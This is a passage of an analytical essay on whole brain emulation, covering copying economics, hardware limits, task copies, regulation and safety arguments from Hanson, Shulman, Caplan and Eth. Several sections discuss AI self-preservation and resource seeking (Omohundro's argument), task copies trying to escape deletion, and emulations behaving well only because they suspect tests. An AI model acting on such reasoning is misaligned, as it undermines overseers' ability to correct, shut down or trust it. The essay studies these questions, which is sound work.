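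In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry, which obstacles had delayed but not prevented. He expected regulation to delay the emulation economy too, and said his book was mainly about what would happen afterwards, when a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly come to dominate the world.

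That is a fair reply to the claim that such growth is impossible, but it does little to support a doubling time of one month. A 3D printer that makes half of its own parts is a long way from a factory that makes advanced chips. Such a factory takes years to build and depends on specialised suppliers in several countries. Even a very fast expansion, from 40 million H100-equivalents to 100 million in one year, would raise the maximum number of emulations only from 2,000 to 5,000. Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010) quotes an earlier forecast by Hanson that investors might make trillions of copies of a few dozen suitable people. Running one trillion emulations would take 500 million times the hardware needed for 2,000.

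### A copy as a competitor

The lawyer in Hanson's example might refuse to be copied because her copy will have exactly her skills and want the same clients. The copy may also feel equally entitled to her house and her marriage. Hanson avoids this second problem by supposing that the original keeps everything unique and knows this before she agrees. But the copy will remember owning the house too, so the arrangement might be harder to accept after the copying than before it.

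Competition for work is a weak deterrent to copying. In the illustrative market, one more lawyer lowers everyone's wage by about two cents an hour, and the copy earns $160 more than it costs. If the original receives even a small share of that, she gains. Refusing to copy herself would not protect her wage, because other lawyers could still copy themselves.

Her reasoning changes if she already has a large family of copies that looks after its joint income. A family that supplied 8,000 of the 10,000 lawyers would gain nothing from adding another, because losing two cents on each existing copy would cost it $160. As wages fall, smaller families would also gain nothing from another copy. At $50 an hour, a family with a fifth of the market would stop adding copies.

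How far wages fall therefore depends on how many separate families compete. In the same example, two equal families that each chose their numbers independently would stop copying when the wage fell to $80. Ten families would stop at about $44 and a hundred at about $40.40. A single family could keep the wage as high as it liked, unless somebody else entered the market. Hanson made the same point in a footnote, defining "a few" willing uploads as enough that they could not conspire to keep wages up.

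### Whether people would want copies

In many rich countries people have fewer children than they could afford, and emulated people might likewise make fewer copies of themselves than they could afford. Hanson acknowledged that few people who would make productive emulations would now choose to work for a bare living. He thought that if people's values stayed as they are, copying would stop well before wages fell to the cost of hardware.

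Hanson argued that the population's values would change. An unusual preference for large families can spread among humans, but slowly. His example is the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. A Hutterite child takes about twenty years to grow up and may reject the parents' way of life. A copied adult can start work at once and begins with exactly the same values as the original mind, including its willingness to be copied.

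Even if few emulated minds are willing to be copied, they could soon outnumber the rest. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 minds are willing, that their number doubles every year, and that the other 990 never copy themselves. After seven years, the willing minds would be a majority, at 1,280. If only one mind were willing at the start, this would take ten years.

At least one of the people scanned has to be willing to make copies. If one person in a hundred is willing and the first 20 people scanned are a random sample, the chance that any of them is willing is only 18 percent. But the sample would probably not be random. Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with extreme and adaptable values, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. People who volunteer for a scan that destroys their brains may also have unusual ideas about what counts as survival.

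### Selection among copies

Emulations that are willing to copy themselves can outnumber the unwilling more easily than they can replace them. If there is hardware for 2,000 emulations and minds that never copy themselves already occupy 990 of those places, the willing can fill only the remaining 1,010. To expand further, they have to take over machines that other minds are using.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how emulations that keep copying themselves might displace others in a competitive market. People make copies until they have bid the price of computing up to the wage an emulation can earn. A slightly more productive group of copies can then pay slightly more for hardware, and other minds that depend on their wages can no longer afford to run. Suppose one emulated lawyer insists on $60 an hour, to pay for its hardware and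 some comforts, while another accepts $42. The second keeps copying itself after the first has stopped, and when the wage falls to $42, the first can't pay its bills.

This works only against minds that have to earn their living. An emulation that owned its computer, or had enough savings, could keep running without working. Hanson's 1994 argument is consistent with this, since he expected emulations reluctant to copy themselves to hold a shrinking share of total wealth, and they could still be comfortable with a smaller share.

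Hanson expected that in the long run, selection would favour the minds that earned the highest return on everything they paid for, including copies, training and rest. Minds that copied themselves wildly just because they liked the company would become more numerous for a while and then lose out. He thought the successful minds would also have to be untroubled by being deleted. A copy might have a small chance of earning a fortune and a large chance of running out of money, and only a mind that saw its own deletion as something like forgetting a drunken evening would accept those odds.

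Shulman thought selection would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the others to free their hardware. It could also use fresh copies for short tasks. Emulations that objected to deletion could not use these methods and would fall behind.

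As evidence that suitable people exist, Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. This shows that the idea is respectable, but a philosopher who accepts it in a survey might not accept it if she faced deletion herself. As Shulman notes, the question also involved only a single successor, not being deleted while another copy lives on.

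Hanson disagreed with much of this in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains without any shared devotion. A mind could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. Such agreements would favour people who could accept them peacefully, but that takes much less selection than loyalty to a superorganism. He also pointed out that copies adapted to different jobs cannot easily merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one central version would give up a lot of innovation. He observed that organisms and firms share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one.

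Hanson's argument about size seems the stronger of the two. Their disagreement matters less for the spread of copying, because in both accounts the minds that accept copying and deletion for the least in return outnumber the rest.

As Shulman summarises it, Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" warned that uncontrolled competition among emulations could remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. A mind that spends money on enjoyment would have less to spend on copying itself than a rival that does not. The blog Bayesian Investor (2017) calls the essay the most serious statement of this worry and quotes Bostrom's phrase for the result, "Disneyland without children", but its writer does not share the worry.

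The argument needs stronger assumptions than the claim that copying would spread. It assumes that enjoyment is a disadvantage, rather than something that helps people work well, and that there is enough variation for selection to act on. Exact copies of a few dozen people differ very little at first, so someone would have to deliberately alter the emulations to remove a trait they all share.

### When an owner decides

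The discussion so far has assumed that a mind must agree to be copied, but Caplan thinks its agreement might not matter. In his review, he asks why emulations would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson reports Caplan's fuller reasoning in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias. Caplan argues that most people would not regard an emulation as human, so their laws would not either. He adds that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in, and could choose to enslave the copies. In a July 2016 post on Econlib, Caplan predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat most mammals, and closer to the way they treat characters in a video game.

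An owner like this would copy a mind whenever the copy would earn more than it cost to run, whatever the mind wanted, and would keep the surplus. If Caplan is right, copying is more likely, and the evidence from birth rates is irrelevant.

Hanson's main reply was that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their copies or die against their will. This is reassuring about the scan itself, but less so about how the copies are treated later. The volunteer would be dead before anyone could break a promise of decent treatment, and the copy could complain only if the law lets it. Hanson had also suggested in 1994 that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies were frozen after death in the hope of revival. They could not bargain unless they had left detailed instructions.

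He also doubted that slavery would win in a competitive market. Most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was fierce, and research on motivation suggests that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical work. He thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody would torture such people to make them more productive. Caplan countered with the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and produced a bomb. Caplan also argued that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, so the rarity of pain in modern workplaces is little evidence of how employers would treat workers who cannot leave.

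Whether emulated minds would copy themselves remains unsettled, because it depends on who is scanned first and under what law. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Caplan says the entire analysis "hinges on which people get emulated" and that no standard theory answers this. Hanson asked him to check five random pages of *The Age of Em* against academic consensus, given the book's assumptions. Caplan judged 80 percent of the claims wrong, while Hanson counted 63 percent wrong from the same answers and traced half of those to Caplan's belief that emulations would be literally like robots. In his shorter assessment on Econlib (2016), Caplan concluded that selecting which people to emulate would leave only a modest difference between emulations and other AI.

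### Laws against copying

A government could have several reasons to forbid copying or require a licence for it. Workers would object to the competition. If every copy could vote, one person could become a majority by buying enough computers to run the copies, so Hanson expected "one man, one vote" to need substantial changes. Courts would have to decide which copies to punish for a crime that one of them committed. Hanson suggested that the law could hold all of them responsible and let them insure against one another.

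But he argued against a ban. Without a world government or a strong treaty, some country would allow copying, and people elsewhere might copy themselves secretly. Delay would also make the change more sudden and more unequal, since computers would be cheaper by then and copies of the first few people scanned could fill more of the jobs.

Hanson preferred a tax on copies, with the proceeds going to people who lost income. In the lawyers' market, a tax of $20 an hour would raise the cost of running an emulation to $60. Copying would stop at about 33,000 lawyers instead of 50,000, and the tax would raise about $670,000 an hour. Hanson admitted that this would move money from very poor copies to relatively rich people. He also warned against especially heavy taxes and against treating emulations as property, because he thought groups segregated from a society are the most likely to rebel against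 it.

Shulman was more pessimistic about regulation. He supposed that an economy of freely copied emulations might double within weeks. A country that allowed copying could then overtake the others in wealth and military power, and those countries would have to drop their own limits on copying or accept its dominance. Only some form of global control could prevent this. He thought that emulations might make such control easier, because rival countries could send joint inspection teams of copies that each side trusted. Regularly resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved state could keep them from carrying away military secrets.

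This pressure depends on the growth rate. If emulations cost $40,000 an hour, a country that banned them would give up almost nothing. Even at $40 an hour, if factories could expand only a few-fold each year, the pressure would build over years and governments would have time to negotiate.

Enforcement also depends on hardware. At present, a secret copy would need 20,000 H100s, which draw about 14 megawatts at full power, excluding cooling, so somebody would notice it. If better chips cut the requirement a thousandfold, the same copy would need the equivalent of 20 H100s, which would fit in three of today's eight-chip servers. Copying would therefore become hard to police at around the time it became profitable.

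Private owners would want limits on copying too. Shulman notes that a company that paid to train an excellent emulation would lose its investment if anyone could copy it. He adds that the temptation to steal it would be greater than for any existing software, because labour is such a large share of business costs. Theft would threaten the emulation even more than the company. Hanson imagined thieves making millions of illicit copies of a stolen mind and torturing them into working, and he expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security as a result.

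Caplan raised the opposite danger, that emulations might overturn the laws and take human property. He supposed that each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. If they lived through a hundred generations in one human year, the chance would be about 40 percent a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the minds running very fast. At five times human speed, they would live through only a fifth of a 25-year generation in a human year, and the same assumption gives a risk of about 0.1 percent. Caplan expected owners to choose people so docile that the danger would not arise.

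### If other AI is cheaper

Hanson's argument assumes that nothing else can do an emulation's work for less. He wrote in 1994 that the era of uploads would end when somebody built human-level AI that needed no more hardware than an upload. If general AI is built before uploads are, that era might never begin.

The chips needed for one emulation can already run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at $16 to $32 an hour each. These models cannot yet do everything a person can, but where a model can do a job, its price limits what anyone will pay an emulation for the same work. Cheaper hardware does not help the emulation compete, because it makes the AI cheaper too. After a thousandfold fall in hardware prices, the emulation would cost $40 an hour and the AI two or three cents. In the lawyers' market, AI models that could do the work would drive the wage far below $40, and no emulated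 lawyer would earn enough to pay for a copy.

Emulations might keep the jobs in which customers insist on a person, or on one particular person. Some people might also want copies for company, or to have more of themselves in the world, and would pay for them out of savings. At $40 an hour, running a copy around the clock would cost about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 years. But copies that earn nothing cannot pay for more copies, so their number could grow only as fast as their owners' wealth.

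## How hardware limits would shape what emulated minds do and want

Hardware could limit what an emulated mind is able to do, give it reasons to seek some things and avoid others, and change what it values. For example, an emulated historian can't keep up with her colleagues if her computer is slow. If the computer is expensive, she may take dull paid work to cover the bill, while caring about history as much as ever. If the program models her synapses too crudely, she may lose interest in history altogether. She writes less history in all three cases, so an observer could easily mistake one cause for another.

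No emulated mind exists, so these claims are all inferred from physics, economics and human psychology. Most of the claims about speed and work come from Hanson.

### How distance feels to a fast mind

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,000 seconds for every second on the clock. A message takes about 60 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back on the fastest cables, which people on a call hardly notice. To this mind, the delay would feel like a minute. If a human colleague took five minutes to answer a question, the wait would feel like three and a half days.

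Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that minds can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals pass between them faster than they can react. For minds running at 1,000 times human speed, he puts the maximum distance between them at 15 kilometres. Light in an optical fibre makes the round trip in 150 microseconds, which would feel to them like 0.15 seconds, close to a quick human reaction time. Fast minds that worked together would therefore have to run on computers in the same city.

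Hanson also expects fast minds to use small bodies. A human-sized robot would seem almost motionless to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's. An arm a thousandth as long, moving at the same speed, finishes a movement in a thousandth of the time, so a body a millimetre or two tall would feel natural to control. Gravity would seem weak, because a body 1.7 millimetres tall falls its own height in 0.019 seconds, which would feel like 19 seconds to the fast mind. A person takes about 0.6 seconds to fall their own height. Wind would be harder to cope with, because a small body has little weight for its surface area.

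The table scales these figures to other speeds.

| Speed | A 60 ms delay feels like | A five-minute wait feels like | Range for easy meetings | Height of matching body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 seconds | 5 minutes | 15,000 km | 1.7 m |
| 5 | 0.3 seconds | 25 minutes | 3,000 km | 34 cm |
| 100 | 6 seconds | 8 hours | 150 km | 1.7 cm |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 3.5 days | 15 km | 1.7 mm |

Existing chips might allow five times human speed at best. At that speed, an emulation would find people tiresomely slow, but it could hold a slightly awkward conversation across the Atlantic and would not need to live near its colleagues. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson gave roughly 1,000 times human speed as his best estimate, and his predictions of tiny bodies and crowded cities depend on that speed.

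High speed would also be wasted on many jobs. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated biologist waiting a month for cells to grow would experience the wait as about 80 years. Even a programmer would experience a one-minute test on an ordinary computer as a 17-hour wait.

### Speed and rank

Hanson expects faster minds to have higher status. In his account, managers run fast to supervise more people, rulers can run faster than the people they rule, and city centres mostly house fast minds. He expects speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, and these levels to become social classes. Minds at the same level could talk normally, but a mind eight times faster would hear a one-minute remark stretched over eight minutes. He also considers giving faster minds more votes, though he notes that this would require intrusive monitoring.

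Such a hierarchy needs hardware that lets people buy as much speed as they can afford. Hanson assumes that cost stays roughly proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. On a machine built from H100s, the cost hardly depends on speed and the maximum is only a few times human speed, so nearly everyone would run at about the same speed. Wealth might then show in whether a mind owned or rented its hardware.

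Slow minds would have trouble taking part in society. At a thousandth of human speed, a mind would take 333 days to do what it experienced as eight hours of work. If it had 30 days to answer a legal claim, it would experience them as only 43 minutes. A Gizmodo article that quotes Sandberg raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with the rest of society.

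In the economy Hanson imagines, even human speed could be too slow. If output doubled every month, a 40-year career at human speed would span 480 doublings, and a worker's initial skills would be useless long before the end. At 1,000 times human speed, the same career would take about 15 days. Minds at human speed would not have this problem if the economy grew at its present pace.

### Paying to keep running

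An emulation would need to pay for computing time to keep running, much as a person pays for food and rent. At today's rental prices, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, so $1 billion would run it for less than three years. Hanson assumes far cheaper hardware, but he expects competition to push most wages down to no more than about four times the cost of that hardware and its utilities. Most emulations would then have to work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience.

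Hanson points out that poor emulations need not feel hungry, sick or exhausted, and could spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings, because the scenery costs far less to run than the brain. But unlike a person who falls behind on the rent, an emulation stops living as soon as nobody pays for its computer.

Someone could restart a stopped emulation from a backup years later, but only if somebody chose to pay for it. Even an emulation with ordinary human values would therefore have good reasons to save money, own its hardware, keep backups in several places and stay on good terms with people who might restart it.

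### Whether it would seek resources without limit

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. The same holds if the goal is to cure malaria or make paper clips. Machines with very different goals would therefore have reason to stay switched on, acquire computing power and prevent anyone from changing their goals, even if they felt no greed or fear of death.

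The argument is strongest for a mind with a goal that more resources would always advance and no other concerns. Few people are like that. The emulated historian needs enough computing to finish her book, and more would help her very little. She may also refuse to steal computing because she cares about honesty or about the owner. People sometimes accept death for the sake of others, or turn down treatment that would prolong their lives. For a mind like hers, the argument supports being prudent about money and hardware, but not pursuing them endlessly.

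An emulation might want more than its donor did, for two reasons. It could always spend more on speed, backups or copies, whereas a person can eat only so many meals. It would also fear losing everything more constantly, because a single unpaid bill or hostile administrator could stop it. But an emulation that trusts its operators to restart it might treat being switched off as sleep, and so have less reason to resist shutdown than Omohundro's argument implies.

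Competition could also produce resource-seeking through the kind of selection that worried Bostrom in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If minds that gather resources multiply and contented ones do not, resource-seekers will make up a growing share of the population even if no individual's goals change.

### Copies that exist for one task

Hanson expects copies he calls "spurs" to do most work. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires when the day is over. Many of its tasks would take about an hour of its time. He estimates that using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the original would learn nothing from the work. Skipping rest should save about that much. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and works 8 of every 24 hours, each hour of work costs $120,000. If it works 12 hours, each hour of work costs $80,000. For a copy that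 starts rested and stops when it is tired, the cost is $40,000.

Short-lived copies could also handle secrets. In one of Hanson's examples, two people who disagree each send a copy into a sealed computer, where one copy shows the other confidential evidence. The only output is a yes or no, which tells the other person whether her copy was convinced. Copies of police officers could search private files in the same way and report only the crimes they found.

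Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of such a copy as forgetting part of their own lives, not as death. Patients already experience something similar with midazolam, a sedative doctors often use that can leave someone awake enough to follow instructions but unable to remember the procedure afterwards. Few patients think the person who spoke to the surgeon died.

If hardware is scarce, a task copy could come very close to this. The operator would save the emulation's state, run it for an hour and then restore the saved version on the same chips, so two copies would never run at the same time.

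A copy that had no doubts at the beginning might change its mind near the end of its hour. It remembers agreeing to the arrangement, but someone else gets the payment and the future. If it has fallen in love or had a good idea during the hour, it will lose something the original never had. A copy that wants to survive has only a few minutes to escape or find someone to bargain with, so the prospect of being ended could make a trustworthy worker desperate.

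Operators could use trials to predict how a copy would react to a task. Copies of one saved state begin with identical attitudes, so if ten finish the same task calmly, the eleventh probably will too. This is better evidence than an employer gets from interviewing a human applicant, but it applies only to similar tasks. Also, any copy that objects during a trial is already facing the outcome it objects to.

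### Slow retirement

An emulation would not age physically, but Hanson expects its mind to become less flexible with experience. After at most a few centuries of its own time, it could no longer compete with younger minds and would retire. He thinks most retirees could afford to keep running if they ran very slowly, and compares them to ghosts.

Retiring an emulation to a very slow speed would be cheap only if memory cost much less than an H100's. Even then, Grace writes, at the slowest speeds Hanson considered, "immortality looks a lot like dying". At his middle estimate, a ten-billionth of human speed, a retiree would experience only about three seconds of an emulation society that lasted a thousand years.

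Such a retiree would also have to trust generations of strangers to keep the machine running and never delete her. Hanson notes that wars and collapses would limit how long slow retirees could expect to last. Storing her on disk would carry much the same risks at a lower cost, so slow retirement seems mainly to comfort people who dislike the idea of stopping completely.

### How an imperfect model could change a person

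A faithful emulation of one person would start with that person's loves, loyalties and fears, since it would copy the synapses and chemistry behind them. A generic model built from many people's brains would have no single donor, so its motives would be harder to predict. Either way, builders short of hardware would be tempted to leave out detail, and some omissions could change the emulation's character.

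Long-term learning is an obvious thing to cut, because leaving it out roughly halves the memory needed for synapses at full precision. The emulation might then resemble Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost most of his ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He kept his personality and many earlier memories, and he could still learn some new movements, which an emulation with no long-term plasticity could not do. It might have to learn again and again that it was an emulation. Its values would hardly drift, but it could not come to trust a new colleague or regret a mistake for longer than a few minutes.

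That might be acceptable in a copy made for an hour's work, so operators might run such models even if better ones existed. Storing the learning variables at half precision could have a subtler effect if the program rounds small changes to zero. The emulation might then learn from a severe fright but never get used to its surroundings through many mild experiences.

A model could also learn by slightly wrong rules. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* warns that uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", since drugs and small genetic differences can substantially alter thinking and personality. The effect of wrong learning rules seems comparable to that of taking a drug every day. Benzodiazepines, which are common sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and some antidepressants change how people process emotion. People taking either can still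 talk normally, so a short conversation might not reveal a problem.

Eth (2017) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that small mistakes may be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. People do often recover well after losing some brain tissue. But a lesion damages one place, whereas a wrong equation affects every synapse of the same type. Drugs similarly act on one kind of receptor throughout the brain, and they can have large effects in tiny doses. Most errors in an emulation would probably be this widespread, because the program would use the same equations for millions of cells.

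Errors in learning could also accumulate. If a learning rule made certain synapses 0.1 percent too strong each day, they would be 44 percent too strong after a year if the errors compounded. Living brains have ways to correct such imbalances, but a model would have them only if its builders had understood and included them.

Builders might instead use machine learning to fill the gaps, adjusting unknown parts of the model until the emulation performed well. This would favour parts that work well, even if they were less human. The emulation might act exactly like the donor for half a minute, then become steadily stranger over the following days while remaining very capable.

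In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. If it were unethical to switch them off, each would occupy a very expensive machine.

### Editing and selection

Even an accurate emulation could change if someone with access to its data edited it. Hanson expects only a limited set of useful tweaks, but even small ones can affect motives. He suggests that some emulations might suppress their sexual desire, since they would not need it to reproduce. An owner might want to weaken an emulation's boredom or strengthen its loyalty.

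Eth expects emulations to avoid edits that would turn them into people they do not want to be. This caution protects them only if they control the editing and can foresee its results, and an early edit might weaken their wish to avoid later ones.

Choosing which minds to copy would change the population's traits even if no individual mind were altered. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people who are as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions. He predicts they would be smart, conscientious, agreeable and often religious. He also expects most of them to have lived for 50 years or more, which he associates with more trust and less crime.

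In a passage quoted by Overcoming Bias, Shulman describes stricter selection for loyalty, which could use exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter simulations that they could not tell from reality. Afterwards, any emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test and behave well. Emulations would be more reliable as long as they kept suspecting tests, but their good behaviour would be weak evidence of what they valued.

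On Econlib, Caplan complains that Hanson's whole analysis assumes emulations are as human as the people reading about them. The assumption is reasonable for an accurate first copy, but it would need fresh evidence after emulations had undergone years of editing or selection for obedience.

### Whether human motives would make emulations safer

Eth argues that emulation would avoid the difficulty of telling a machine what people value. Nobody knows how to define fairness or happiness precisely enough for a program to follow, but an emulation would not need the definitions because it would inherit its donor's compassion. Psychologists and psychiatrists already have some ability to recognise dangerous traits in people, and could use it to screen emulations.

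He also argues that a bad emulation would be easier to stop than a bad AI designed from scratch. Billions of people have human-level intelligence, and none has taken over the world. A designed AI might be far more capable than any person from the start, and could probably improve itself faster than an emulation could understand and redesign its own brain.

This comparison works better for one emulation than for thousands. People find it hard to conspire in large numbers, partly because they want different things. The superorganisms that Shulman describes could coordinate much better, and so might pose a greater risk to human values. Copies of one person would also share any hidden fault.

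Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI would be the most dangerous type, because it would be too messy to align easily and would lack human compassion. Eth's graph shows expected safety falling as AI becomes more brain-like, then rising sharply close to a complete copy. An emulation that reasoned well but lacked part of the chemistry behind guilt or sympathy could therefore be near the bottom of the curve, even if its builders thought they had reached the top.

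### The move from emulations to other AI

Bostrom raised a different objection to developing emulations first. He expected designed AI to eventually become more powerful than emulations, so people would still face the dangers of the transition to designed AI. Starting with emulations would only add another dangerous transition before it.

Eth replies that emulations would make the later transition safer because a team of unusually wise and ethical emulated researchers, thinking much faster than people, would have more time to solve the problem. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon similarly describes emulation as an unstable resting point that might still help people build safe AI.

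Eth relies partly on Hanson's estimate that emulations could run at 1,000 times human speed, and Eth's argument is much weaker on existing chips. At five times human speed, which is a very optimistic figure, 100 emulated researchers would experience a combined 500 years in one calendar year. Renting the hardware would cost about $35 billion, while 500 human researchers working 2,000 hours at $200 an hour would cost $200 million for the same year. The advantage of emulation would be that one researcher could follow a line of thought for five years while a rival laboratory did one year's work. That could be valuable in a race, but it is far less than the thousand years implied by Hanson's estimate.

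Eth also admits that the economy Hanson describes might undo the benefit. Firms would choose emulations for how profitable they are rather than how ethical, and fierce competition might lead firms to skip precautions when building more powerful AI.

### Conditions that depend on computers

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) put more weight on the circumstances in which emulations arrive. They conclude, as Sandberg did in his earlier work on hardware overhangs, that emulation would probably be safer if it came early. They also think, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may help, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

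Computer security matters a great deal in their analysis. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour open research. They think publishing the methods would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if they can't.

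The threat of theft would affect kind emulations as well as ruthless ones. An emulation that fears someone will copy or erase it has reason to hide, gather spare hardware and distrust its neighbours. Secure ownership would remove much of that reason without changing the emulation's values.

### Doubts about trusting a copied person

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* questions whether a copied person would be more trustworthy than other AI. According to the memo, developers can see far more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and will have spent much more effort on designing and testing the models. Ordinary people are not always trustworthy, and even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has experienced. Small chemical changes already alter personality, and making the copy more intelligent would be a much bigger change.

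The memo also argues that there is little need for an emulation as a working example of human values. Language models have learned a great deal about those values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to use an emulation to study what people value, but a weaker reply to Eth, because a system can describe compassion accurately without acting on it.

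An emulation's builders could record every spike in it, but they couldn't read its intentions from those spikes without understanding how it thinks. The appeal of emulation is that people might copy a brain without that understanding. Builders who did so would have to judge the emulation by its behaviour, as people judge one another. That works fairly well among people because they share a biology that has been tested over a very long time. A first emulation would share that biology only as far as the model was accurate.

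Long trials would help, since errors in learning may take months to appear. But even a year of expensive testing would reveal little about how the emulation would behave after someone copied it or gave it power.

Such trials could also mistreat the emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers should avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims could conflict for emulations, because aligning them might involve deceiving them, making them suffer or destroying them. Staging emergencies, editing motives and deleting copies would make an emulation easier to control, but would also give it good reasons to resent the people in charge if it has its donor's feelings.
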